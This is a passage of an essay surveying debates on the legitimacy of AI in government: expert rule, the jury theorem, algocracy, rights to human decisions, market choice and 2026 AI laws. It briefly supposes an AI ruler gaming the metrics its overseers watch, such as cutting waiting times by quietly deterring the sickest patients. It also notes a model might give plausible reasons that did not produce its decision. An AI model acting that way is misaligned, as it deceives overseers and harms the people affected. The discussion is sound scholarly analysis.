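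Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to follow people's considered ideals instead of their immediate preferences. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them, which teaches models to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would train models for competence, measured by results such as whether a business plan produces a working business. Accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law would limit how models could pursue those results. Models could still adapt to local customs and to disputes where neither side is plainly right, such as growth versus conservation.

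They argue that majorities and large minorities hold values that no AI should promote. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. But their own minimum standards may not exclude this view. In the more than 130 jurisdictions where physical punishment in the home is legal, an assistant could describe its harms accurately, obey the law and still help a parent use it. To refuse, the assistant would need another value, such as a child's right not to be hit, and someone would have to choose that value.

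Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that this approach is undemocratic by arguing that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. That is true, but good norms can also come from someone with no right to impose them. Their more persuasive argument is that training on the ratings of hired workers isn't democratic either. They would publish the minimum standards and let affected communities challenge them. Most choices in a health budget would fall among the disputes they leave open, so their proposal removes less from public control than it first seems.

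### Acting without knowing which theory is right

An AI ruler would also need a way to act when it was unsure which moral theory was correct. It could choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, as in the example of the assistant and the meat. With two theories, the expected choiceworthiness of option A is p₁v₁(A) + p₂v₂(A), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each theory is right, and v₁(A) and v₂(A) are the values of A under each theory.

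Suppose the ruler can fund either a surgical ward or home care for severely disabled people. It gives 60% credence to a theory on which the best option is the one that produces the most years of healthy life, and 40% to one that gives priority to the worst-off. The ward scores 10 and home care 7 on the first theory, while the ward scores 2 and home care 9 on the second. Weighted by credence, the ward's total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and home care's is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8. The ruler therefore funds home care, although the ward is better on the theory it considers more likely. This seems sensible, because the ward is only 3 points better on the first theory and 7 points worse on the second.

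The result depends on treating a point from one theory as equal to a point from the other, and neither theory provides a way to convert between them. If the second theory's points are worth half as much, the ward wins by 6.4 to 6.0. An extreme theory can also determine the result by itself. Suppose all the other theories score options from 0 to 10, and the ruler gives 1% credence to a theory on which the ward is a wrong of 1,000 points. That theory takes 10 points off the ward's total, so the ward loses however the other theories score the options.

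Bentham's Bulldog suggests a different method in case there are no moral facts. The AI would act as if moral theories held seats in a parliament, in proportion to how many people would accept each theory after ideal reflection. An extreme theory with 1% of the seats could be outvoted, but someone would have to choose the voting rules and predict what people would believe after that reflection.

### The jury theorem

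Defenders of democracy can reply that ordinary voters may get better results than experts. The jury theorem, proved by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, concerns a vote between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

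If each voter is right with probability 0.55, the majority in a group of three is right about 57% of the time, in a group of 101 about 84%, and in a group of 1,001 about 99.9%. With 1,001 voters, about 551 choose correctly on average, which is 50 more than a majority requires. Chance typically moves that count by only about 16 votes, so the majority is rarely wrong. On these assumptions, a majority vote of 1,001 such citizens would be right more often than an expert who was right 95% of the time.

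The theorem applies equally to voters who do slightly worse than chance, but in that case adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time with 101 voters and only about 0.1% of the time with 1,001. The public may be this unreliable on some subjects. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which people got the direction of long-term trends wrong for most major measures of global development.

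Voters also share sources of information, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that the 1,001 voters read 11 newspapers, with 91 readers each, and always vote as their paper recommends. If each paper is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, there are effectively only 11 votes, and the majority is right about 63% of the time. If everyone follows the same paper, the figure falls to 55%, however many people vote.

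AI could make voters more reliable, but it could also make their errors more alike. *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes giving everyone an AI that explains political choices, so that citizens become better informed and keep their power. If better information raised each voter's reliability from 0.55 to 0.60, a majority of 101 voters would be right about 98% of the time instead of 84%. But the essay also describes research in Japan in which AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read much of the party's website but little from established newspapers. If millions of people took that advice, they would all make the same mistake.

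Even with independent voters, the theorem doesn't show that the public, rather than an AI ruler, should have the final say. The ruler could poll the citizens, count their answers as evidence and add everything else it knew. If it combined the evidence well, it should be at least as reliable as the vote. The theorem therefore gives a ruler a good reason to consult the public.

It also assumes that there is a right answer. A large electorate might correctly judge whether home care prevents more falls than a new ward, because that question has a right answer. But if there is no correct answer to how much an extra year of life is worth compared with relief from pain, a voter can't have a 0.55 chance of being right about it. The case for experts has the same problem, because experts can't know the correct answer if there isn't one.

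### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if there is a right answer and the AI knows it, that wouldn't entitle it to rule. He calls the step from "you know better" to "you may give the orders" the expert/boss fallacy. Rost applies the idea to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for risk. Even a perfect prediction of who will reoffend wouldn't settle who may decide on a person's liberty. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing, but only with warnings about the tool's limits, and the score could not determine the sentence.

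Estlund's point shows that the argument for expert rule is incomplete. One could complete it by adding that power is legitimate whenever it produces the best results, but that premise needs its own defense. It is easier to defend when lives depend on the decision than in the case of the investor and her careless friend. If an AI could prevent thousands of deaths in an epidemic, "you're not my boss" would be a weak reason to ignore its advice. But people could follow the advice and still keep the power to refuse it next time.

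### Whether people could check an AI ruler

Joseph Raz's service conception is one account of how superior knowledge can create authority. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient who wants to recover may do better by following a doctor's instructions than by working out the dose herself. She doesn't have to understand the pharmacology, but she has to be able to tell whether the doctor's patients get better.

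Governments already rely on this kind of check. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but anyone can see whether inflation is close to its target. Legislators can question the bank's governor with help from their own economists, and politicians can choose a different governor. These checks still work if the bank explains its decisions badly.

Rost argues that a very large gap in ability would weaken all these checks at once. An AI ruler might change society so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could predict which statistics people would use to judge it and influence those statistics. It might also be the only one able to tell whether they still measured anything people cared about. If it halved hospital waiting times by quietly discouraging the sickest patients from applying, overseers who looked only at waiting times would think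 it had done well.

Some checks would still work. A chess player can see that a computer has beaten her without understanding its moves, and people could see whether fewer babies were dying or the prisons were filling up. Raz's condition could therefore support an AI's authority over a limited task whose results people can measure themselves. It gives much less support to a ruler that also decides what counts as success, as Lechterman's does, or to one whose plans will take a century to judge.

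### Living under rules of one's own making

Lechterman describes a recent argument that people would feel alienated from a society whose policies they hadn't decided on themselves, even if the policies served them well. He isn't sure how much this matters, and he thinks many people might accept the alienation in return for much less injustice. Someone who is going hungry, for example, could reasonably prefer a fair system she didn't help to design.

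Slater makes this more precise with the example of an assistant who orders new furniture without asking his employer. She can object even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told him to make such decisions himself, he would have done nothing wrong, but the choice still wouldn't be hers. Slater thinks a society is autonomous only if it authorises the important decisions that shape its life. Landru's policies would not meet this condition, because people would not have authorised them, even though they would have chosen the same ones.

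Casting one vote among millions hardly makes someone the author of a law, and the losing side voted against it. Slater answers that the autonomy belongs to the group, which can decide something together even when no member decides it alone. This might seem to let the group authorise Landru's rule in a single referendum. He replies that autonomy, for a group as for a person, requires continuing control over enough important decisions, so the public has to vote regularly.

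The public also has to know what it is voting for. Slater would let an AI draft laws if the public could approve or reject them and could learn why the AI preferred them to the alternatives. Not everyone would need to follow the explanation, as long as some people could follow it and explain it to the rest. That might work for a system whose reasoning is hidden, because better tools could reveal it. But Rost thinks a far more capable system might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. If such a system were limited to policies that people could understand, it would lose some of the advantage that made it attractive as a ruler. Slater thinks a society that wants to govern itself has to accept that loss.

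## The case that humans must take binding decisions

Slater would let an AI draft laws if people could refuse them. Other writers apply a similar rule to every decision that binds someone, down to a single claim for unemployment benefit. They would let an AI system advise, but they think a human must make the decision and answer for it, however accurate the system is and however carefully it has collected people's wishes.

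Much of this debate goes back to John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise so much of the information that they limit what people can do and understand within it. This is milder than rule by an AI. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software sends each new item to whichever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. This wastes less and moves stock faster, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions.

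Danaher argues that heavy reliance on algorithms could make government less legitimate. A legitimate procedure for making coercive decisions must let people take part in it and understand it, and such reliance leaves less room for either. People need to know more than what a system is for, because a taxpayer who is told only that software picks out likely tax evaders can't challenge the factors that led it to pick her.

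Danaher doesn't want governments to get rid of these systems, though. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and software can find patterns in financial records that their staff would miss. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He concludes that the systems may be worth having and still make government less legitimate.

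### Reasons that citizens can inspect

The publicity argument extends Christiano's idea of public equality from parliaments to agencies and courts. An elected assembly's authority comes from that equality, while a benefits office has authority mainly because it carries out what the assembly decided. Citizens therefore need a way to check that it does. On this argument, an official decision must serve the lawmaker's ends and rest on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and the people it affects must be able to find out those reasons.

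Older software could meet these conditions because programmers wrote the legal rules into it and a person could read them. A machine-learned system adjusts many numbers until it sorts past cases correctly, then sorts new cases by how closely they resemble the old ones. Deciding a case this way is like fining a driver for speeding because he owns a sports car and sports-car owners often speed. He may well have been speeding, but the fine is based on how other people drive, and nobody measured his speed.

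Suppose Ana resigns from a restaurant after her employer pays her late three months in a row, and then claims unemployment benefit. The law denies benefit to people who leave a job without good cause. An official who refuses her claim might write that late wages don't count as good cause. Ana may disagree, but she knows what to argue about. She can produce her bank statements or find an earlier ruling that went the other way, and voters who think the law is too harsh can ask their representatives to change it.

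Now suppose a machine-learned system refuses the claim because it resembles claims that officials refused in the past. The system puts the chance that she is ineligible at 82%, given her age, her industry and her short time in the job. None of these is a legal reason to refuse her, and she can't rebut them, because she did work in a restaurant for five months. If officials used to refuse restaurant workers too readily, the system will have learned to do the same. The refusal might be correct, but nobody can tell from the score whether it follows the law that parliament passed.

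The agency could add an explanation, such as a counterfactual one, which identifies a small change that would have altered the result. Ana might learn that the system would have accepted her claim if she had worked two months longer. This would help her predict what the system does, but she still wouldn't know why two months should matter when the legal test is good cause.

Language models complicate the argument because they can write reasons in legal terms. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool that would use hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases to recommend approving, denying or modifying each claim, and would supply its own analysis. If the draft cites the right law and the right facts, Ana can dispute it just as she would dispute an official's letter. But she may not be able to tell whether the stated reasons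 produced the recommendation or the model reached it another way and wrote a plausible justification. This may not matter much to a tribunal, which can check whether the reasons hold up, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know how the system will treat future claims.

### Deciding, sorting and flagging

The publicity argument has less force against systems that only flag cases, because a statistical pattern is a more reasonable basis for asking someone questions than for refusing her an income. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month and software picks 500 for an official to investigate. The official has to find a legal reason before refusing any of them. The people whose claims the software picks may still wait longer for their money, and the agency owes them an explanation, particularly if most of them live in one neighbourhood.

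Sorting falls in between. If software divides the claims into a fast queue and a slow one, and officials approve the fast queue without reading it, the software has in effect decided those claims. *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a reply to Danaher, finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms as decision support despite the threat to legitimacy. How much support the algorithms give, however, depends on what officials do with the output.

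Some steps in public decisions have never come with reasons. A police officer who writes a speeding ticket checks the driver's face against his licence, and nobody expects her to explain how she recognised him. If a roadside camera identifies him instead, nobody loses an explanation they would otherwise have received.

Defenders of the publicity argument also accept that a machine-learned system could legitimately make some decisions, provided that the institutions around it give reasons. Citizens must be able to learn why the government introduced the system, and people must be able to appeal to a body that decides without automation. So software could refuse Ana's claim as long as a human tribunal would hear her appeal and explain its ruling. The right to appeal does little for people who are too ill or too busy to use it, because the software's decision is then final.

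### A public will that depends on the procedure

The publicity argument assumes that a lawmaker has already decided what the benefits system is for. It leaves open whether an AI system could replace the lawmaker by working out what the public wants. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, consider systems that collect people's opinions in their own words and summarise what the group thinks. They ask why such a system shouldn't replace voting if it captures more of what people mean than a vote does.

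Their answer begins with the claim that a group has no will independent of some procedure for finding it. In one of their examples, put here in terms of health spending, seven people rank a surgical ward, home care and dentistry. Four rank them in that order. Two prefer home care, then dentistry, then the ward, and one prefers dentistry, then home care, then the ward. If only first choices count, the ward wins with four votes out of seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, home care beats the ward by 9 points to 8. Everyone has reported their preferences truthfully, and nothing else in these rankings shows which result the group really wants.

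What people say they want also depends on how someone asks. Secret and open ballots can produce different results, because a secret ballot protects voters from pressure while an open one makes them answer to their neighbours.

Revel and Pénigaud treat an AI summary as one reasonable picture of public opinion among several, which people should use for guidance. It might show, for example, that two hostile groups both want shorter waiting times, and politicians could act on that. But a government that claimed the summary was the will of the people could treat anyone who disagreed as an opponent of the people.

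Revel and Pénigaud admit that elections have the same problem, because a vote also reaches its result by one procedure among many. The lack of an independent collective will therefore can't by itself explain why a vote may bind people and an AI summary may not. Their case depends mostly on their other arguments, beginning with transparency. Voters understand that each ballot adds one to the count, and they can see that everyone else understands it too. People have no such shared understanding of how a language model turns 100,000 written opinions into one recommendation. Someone who wrote three careful pages can't tell whether they counted as much as her neighbour's two lines, so she can't tell whether she had an equal share of control. Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that people can give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand.

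The result would also be hard to contest. A minister who closes a hospital can be held to her stated reasons when the next closure comes up, and she can lose her job over them. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so its justifications are a poor guide to what it will do next, and it has no job to lose. Revel and Pénigaud add that if people thought the system was superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement. People would then defer to it blindly, even if their original permission was conditional.

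These objections apply more to opaque systems than to computers. A program that counted opinions by a published rule, and that any political party could rerun, would be about as transparent as a ballot count. A legislature could also put an AI-written summary to an ordinary vote, so that people still made the binding decision. In practice, it may be harder to keep such a summary advisory. If a council follows its AI summary 50 times in a row, and newspapers demand an explanation the first time it doesn't, the summary has come close to binding.

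### A legal right to a human decision

European lawmakers worried about automated decisions long before machine learning was common. In 1978 France prohibited court rulings on people's conduct that relied on automated personality profiles. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including for people who explicitly consent. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the earlier European laws had little practical effect. Under official guidance on the GDPR, Article 22 also doesn't apply if a human reviews the decision in a "meaningful" way, but the regulation doesn't say how to judge the quality of the review.

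Revel and Pénigaud cite Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when they connect their argument with the right to a human decision, but Huq rejects a general right of this kind. He thinks it can't be justified as a way to make decisions more accurate, protect people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, correct faults in how the state reasons, or prevent wider social harm. Machines can in principle predict more accurately than people, and insisting on human judgement can lead to worse results. In 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to give up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human judgement that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

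Huq also doubts that any decision is made purely by a machine, since people choose a system's design and the data it learns from. He thinks the real issue is when humans take part. A person who sets the rules in advance and a person who reviews Ana's file afterwards are both involved, but only the reviewer can notice that her wages were late.

Huq favours a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for instance, about 30 of every 100 people who score 30% do what it predicts. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. But Huq would not let machines make morally charged judgements or decide cases with nothing suitable to predict. He considers benefit decisions in general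 suitable for machines, but whether late wages gave Ana good cause to resign looks like a moral judgement, so his limits may return her case to a human official.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or protecting people's dignity. He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the automated process, either as well as within it or instead. For Ana, this could mean that claimants have a say in the system's design, she can contest her refusal, and a regulator can switch the system off.

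### Officials are opaque too

Nobody can observe an official's reasoning directly either, and officials forget or hide their real reasons. Huq points out that people deal with one another without knowing how brains produce thoughts. Investigators can also test software in ways they can't test a person, such as by changing one detail of Ana's claim and running it again.

A machine-learned system can be opaque in several ways at once, so the comparison with a human official isn't quite even. Engineers can't simply read reasons off the numbers inside the system, and it may fail on a case that looks ordinary to a person. The officials who use it may not understand it, and the company that sells it may keep the details secret. An official's mind is also opaque, but the law and the evidence in front of her are usually open, and Ana can question her at a hearing.

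Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects to Danaher differently, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. An official who hides her reasons wrongs Ana because she owes Ana an explanation, but a program owes Ana nothing. Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for their criticism.

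This only slightly weakens the case against automated benefit decisions, because the agency owes Ana an explanation whatever tools it uses. It more seriously weakens the case against an AI ruler that no person or agency is accountable for.

One argument for human decision-makers, which would apply even if AI systems were transparent, is that officials can disagree. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government as a place where officials with different views contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. If a government ordered its benefits office to cut off a religious minority, some officials would refuse and others would tell a journalist, whereas software might carry out the order overnight. A developer could train a model to refuse such orders, but whoever controls the model could retrain it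 more easily than they could change how 5,000 officials behave. Officials can also use their independence to obstruct good laws, so this argument supports keeping some people in the process more than it supports giving them every decision.

### Approvers who only sign

Human decisions lose much of their value if the human only signs what the software produces. Under the Nevada plan, at least one human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, so a referee could go from about 13 rulings in a 40-hour week to 480. If the tool were wrong in 5% of cases, she would have to spot 24 mistakes a week, and five minutes is hardly enough to read the transcript of a short hearing. Agreeing would also be easier than disagreeing, since a referee who disagreed would have to revise the ruling and the department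 would investigate the discrepancy.

The automation research that Lazar and Pascal cite suggests that people are bad at this kind of supervision, but officials don't always defer to automated systems. Staff at Sweden's public employment service seem to have intervened in the results of a profiling tool much more than its designers intended.

More human intervention can make decisions worse. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of those mistakes but overturn 40 correct decisions. That leaves 60 wrong decisions, ten more than before. Danaher mentions a similar problem in chess, where a top player may be a worse partner for a computer because she is too inclined to second-guess it. Someone who wants a human to be answerable for each decision might accept the ten extra mistakes, but the people harmed by them might not.

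Danaher also doubts that review would restore public understanding. Few citizens or judges could follow the technical evidence, so most would have to trust the specialists who explained it. Something like rule by experts would then replace rule by algorithm. Courts already depend on experts in medicine and engineering, but Danaher considers this dependence a compromise that people should end if they can.

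His worry is most serious for systems that even specialists can't interpret. In a case like Ana's, a referee doesn't need to understand the software if she can read the file and reach her own view before seeing the recommendation. At an hour per case, she could do this for 40 claims a week, but Nevada would then lose much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

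## The case for individual choice and existing institutions

Ana can't take her benefit claim to a different agency, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can often switch to another. Some writers conclude that most AI systems need no public authorisation, as long as people can choose among systems with different values. Others think AI does need democratic control and already has it, because courts, regulators and elected legislatures can govern it as they govern other matters. Both groups reject special democratic procedures for AI, such as a citizens' panel on a model's rules.

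### What "democratising AI" means

Part of the disagreement is about words. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four aims that go by the same name:

- Democratising use makes AI tools cheap and easy enough for almost anyone.
- Democratising development helps more people build them. More than 1,000 volunteers, for example, spent a year creating BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
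- Democratising profits spreads the money, through taxes or through a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall.
- Democratising governance gives the people AI affects some influence over whether, how and by whom it is used, developed and shared.

Making the use of AI more democratic can conflict with making its governance more democratic. For example, the public might vote to restrict a tool for discovering drugs because it can also be used to discover toxins. Seger and colleagues think democratic governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it.

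Both groups of sceptics can accept wide use and a large number of developers. People who rely on individual choice need both, since people can choose only among systems that exist and that they can afford. Both groups could also accept a tax on AI profits if a parliament passed it. They object to the fourth aim, for different reasons. Supporters of individual choice deny that the public should govern the values of a private product. Defenders of existing institutions accept public governance but don't think it needs new kinds of participation.

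### When people can go elsewhere

Steingrüber and Baum think that a bowling club that lets only men wear trousers coerces nobody who can easily join another club, and that the same applies to an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Choice can also satisfy more people than voting. If 60% of users want such an assistant and 40% don't, a vote disappoints the 40%, while offering both kinds of assistant can suit everyone.

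But people can have several brands to pick from and still have little choice. Suppose a shopper can pick from five assistants, four of which run on the same model and refuse to buy meat. Her only alternative is the fifth, and she loses it if that company switches to the same model. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against both monopolies and systems whose values are too similar.

Small communities may have trouble getting a system of their own. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls democratic control of large language models illusory, because designing and producing them takes so much technology, organisation and energy that only powerful entities can run them. BLOOM is a partial counterexample, although its volunteers had French government funding and a company coordinating them. A community could also adapt a model that someone else has released. If building a model cost $100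 million and adapting one cost $1 million, a community of 50,000 would pay $2,000 per person to build its own or $20 per person to adapt one. The community's choice would then depend on whether developers keep releasing models that others may modify.

Switching can be hard even when there is an alternative. A small firm may have three years of records and working routines tied to one assistant, and the developer can change the rules after the firm has come to depend on it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya et al., 2024) gives such a change as an example of a decision that may deserve a democratic process, whether people depend on the model economically or emotionally. A law requiring companies to let customers take their data elsewhere would help, but individual choice would then depend on a legislature to pass the law and a regulator to enforce it.

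A more basic problem is that the person who chooses a system is often not the person it assesses. An employer may choose among ten brands of screening software, but the applicant has to accept the one the employer bought. She can apply for other jobs, but if most large employers use the same product, it may reject her each time for the same reason. When a government imposes the system, as with Ana's claim or a bail hearing, the person may have no alternative.

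Individual choice also does little to protect third parties. Someone who buys a voice-cloning tool with no safeguards may be satisfied with it, but the woman who gets a fraudulent call in her son's voice never chose it. More competition could make this worse, since a fraudster needs only one permissive system. Restricting a technique is also difficult. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers withheld the code for copying styles in generated art because people might misuse it. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique for a publicly available model, and then released the code.

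Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the case for a democratic decision is stronger when three conditions hold: the decision affects third parties, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the procedure. An assistant's refusal to buy meat usually fails the second condition. A decision about how safe a powerful model must be before its release could meet all three. They offer these conditions as rough guides, but they explain fairly well why the bowling club is a good model for decisions about a chatbot's manners but not for decisions about bail.

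### What a majority should not settle

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that letting a majority choose a chatbot's values would often be bad for democracy. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, from homogenising democracy, which seeks the values of the good majority and imposes them on everyone else. If a town that was 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim voted on everything anyone wanted to build there, the Muslims might never get a mosque, because most voters would think it taught a false religion.

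Masley thinks a vote on a model's values would have a similar effect, and would surprise many of the people who ask for one because the public is more conservative than they are. He points to a poll in which more Americans had a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, and expects that a model built to match the median American would express uncertainty about evolution. He would prefer rival communities to have powerful models of their own, none of which claimed to speak for all good people, and would leave the Taliban to build their own chatbot or do without one.

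The mosque example shows what is wrong with unlimited majority rule, but few supporters of democracy defend that. Christiano, for example, denies that a majority has any authority to violate freedom of conscience. A town could protect the right to build places of worship and still vote on how tall they may be. Similarly, a legislature could protect people's right to use models that express unpopular views while regulating how those models affect others.

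Masley's point about public opinion concerns the quality of the values, not who may choose them. He is glad that today's models share many of his views. If a new owner rewrote his favourite model to doubt evolution, he could stop using it, but he could not complain that the owner had no right to do it. His solution of separate models also assumes that the members of each community agree with one another. The Taliban's chatbot would presumably suit the Taliban, but Afghan women might also have to use it.

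He thinks the public has a right to control some dangers rather than leave everything to the market. These dangers include new weapons and the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. He argues that people should likewise have a say in whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons. He would even reconsider whether the Taliban's opinions mattered if AI ever came to run all of society. He is therefore quite close to Ovadya and colleagues on the largest decisions.

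People disagree, though, about when a private product becomes a public danger. Masley thinks data centres harm their neighbours no more than ordinary industry does, and many of the neighbours disagree. A company that profits from the answer shouldn't decide who is right. Someone with public authority has to, and existing institutions already have that authority.

### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

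One of Himmelreich's objections is that the demand to democratize AI has weak grounds, because it doesn't answer any real need for legitimation. A firm that designs a spam filter doesn't seem to need the public's permission any more than a bakery does for its recipes. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that a just society lets people take part in determining what they do and under what conditions. If an algorithm sets a courier's hours and pay, she has a claim to influence it, even if it treats her well. This is a good answer for the courier, but it doesn't apply to the spam filter, so Himmelreich may still be right about a lot of software.

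He also thinks new procedures would be redundant because they overlap with institutions that already govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. If a law requires generative AI to watermark its output, for example, it would be odd to say the public has decided that companies may replace their translators with AI as long as the translations are watermarked. They conclude that people need a further democratic say wherever the law is neutral and a system has dominating influence over their lives.

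That reply may apply too broadly. Laws on food labels also don't settle whether a supermarket may replace its cashiers with machines, and a legislature may have deliberately left that question to the supermarket. Silence is weak evidence of a decision when the technology is six months old and lawmakers have barely heard of it, but better evidence when they have debated the question and could easily act.

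Another objection is that participation takes time, money and the freedom to organise. Himmelreich points out that the people an unjust system hurts most tend to have the least of these. Suppose a city uses 200 AI systems and wants 50 residents to spend four days a year on each. That comes to 40,000 days of work, and if the city doesn't pay for them, retired professionals will do more of it than single parents with two jobs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends scaling participation to the risk and also counting the damage that harmful systems do. If only the five most dangerous systems got a panel, the total would fall to 1,000 days, and the city could afford to pay people.

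Payment may not enable everyone to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman note that many people who claim unemployment benefits are unable to work, and so may be unable to sit on a panel about the software used to assess them. They suggest representing such people in other ways, and asking the public to help govern systems more than to help design them, because design takes more labour. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, share Himmelreich's worry about the burden and propose indirect democratic oversight instead. They add that AI could make it much easier for people to contest a decision than it is with a government office.

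Himmelreich's fourth objection is that democratising AI is morally short-sighted and creates oversights and moral problems of its own. For example, a panel on benefits software might spend its four days on error rates and never ask whether the benefit is enough to live on. A good chair could widen the agenda, but a legislature that sets both the benefit and the rules for the software can more easily consider both together.

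Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. If hiring software discriminates against a minority, giving everyone a vote on it may not help, since the majority may not care. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process that effectively represented oppressed groups would probably reduce such injustice. But they concede that there may be better ways to reduce it, and they don't think a majority vote alone would be enough. An enforceable right against discrimination may protect a minority better than a tenth of the seats on a panel.

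Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), who favour participation, offer some support for this in *Power to the People?*. They think some values and norms are better decided by democratic institutions and written into law, because citizens there hold rights and decision-makers answer to them; a company owes much less to the people it invites to a workshop.

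Other critics think scepticism like Himmelreich's goes too far. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, though they allow that it may have real drawbacks. Noorman and Swierstra (2023), in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, object that people who want to control AI from outside underestimate how much AI already influences democratic processes. If voters learn about AI policy from chatbots, the companies that a parliament is supposed to regulate may help form the opinions it acts on. This is a serious problem, but a citizens' panel whose members use the same chatbots would also have it.

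Existing institutions also have authority only within their own borders. Seger and colleagues say that using them avoids having to invent new ones, but that they can get stuck in old political fights and cover only decisions made within democratic societies. A user in a dictatorship has no say through her own legislature or the legislature of the country where the developer works.

### What the laws of 2026 reach

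Whether legislatures, courts and regulators are enough depends partly on what they do. The European Union has gone furthest, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks to safety and fundamental rights. These rules cover how developers test and release a model, but mostly let them choose its values.

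The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to Ana's case, since they cover software that assesses claims for public benefits. However, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The same law does settle one question of values. Starting in December 2026, it bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. Lawmakers may have been able to agree on this ban because hardly anyone disputes it.

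Elected politicians can pass a law without filling in the details themselves. *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* examines the technical standards, voluntary codes and supervised trials that help put the AI Act into practice, and finds that none of them is inherently democratic. A parliament can legitimately leave such details to others, as it does with civil servants, only if it can see and reverse what they decide.

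American states have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws concern disasters, such as a model helping someone kill dozens of people, and both leave developers to write their own safety plans. Illinois instead regulates decisions about individuals. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating on grounds such as race or sex when they hire, promote or dismiss people. This gives job applicants, who can't choose an employer's software, some protection whatever its developer's values.

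California also has a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. This law affects how a model behaves in conversation, so legislatures can clearly regulate a model's values, but they have good reasons not to do it often. A government that wrote a chatbot's views on religion or abortion would be doing what Masley fears, with far more power than a town council.

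The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, calls for companies to supervise themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the scale in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), accountability fails if outsiders get no information, if no competent body can examine it, or if nothing happens to those who do wrong. An auditor may supply the information, but the accord fails on the last point because it has no penalties. The state laws do better because elected legislatures passed them and officials can enforce them.

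None of these measures determines whether an assistant should buy meat for its user, or which side of a moral dispute it should present more favourably. The developer still decides most such questions, and the user's main protection is being able to stop using the assistant.

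## Voting and other rules for adding up preferences

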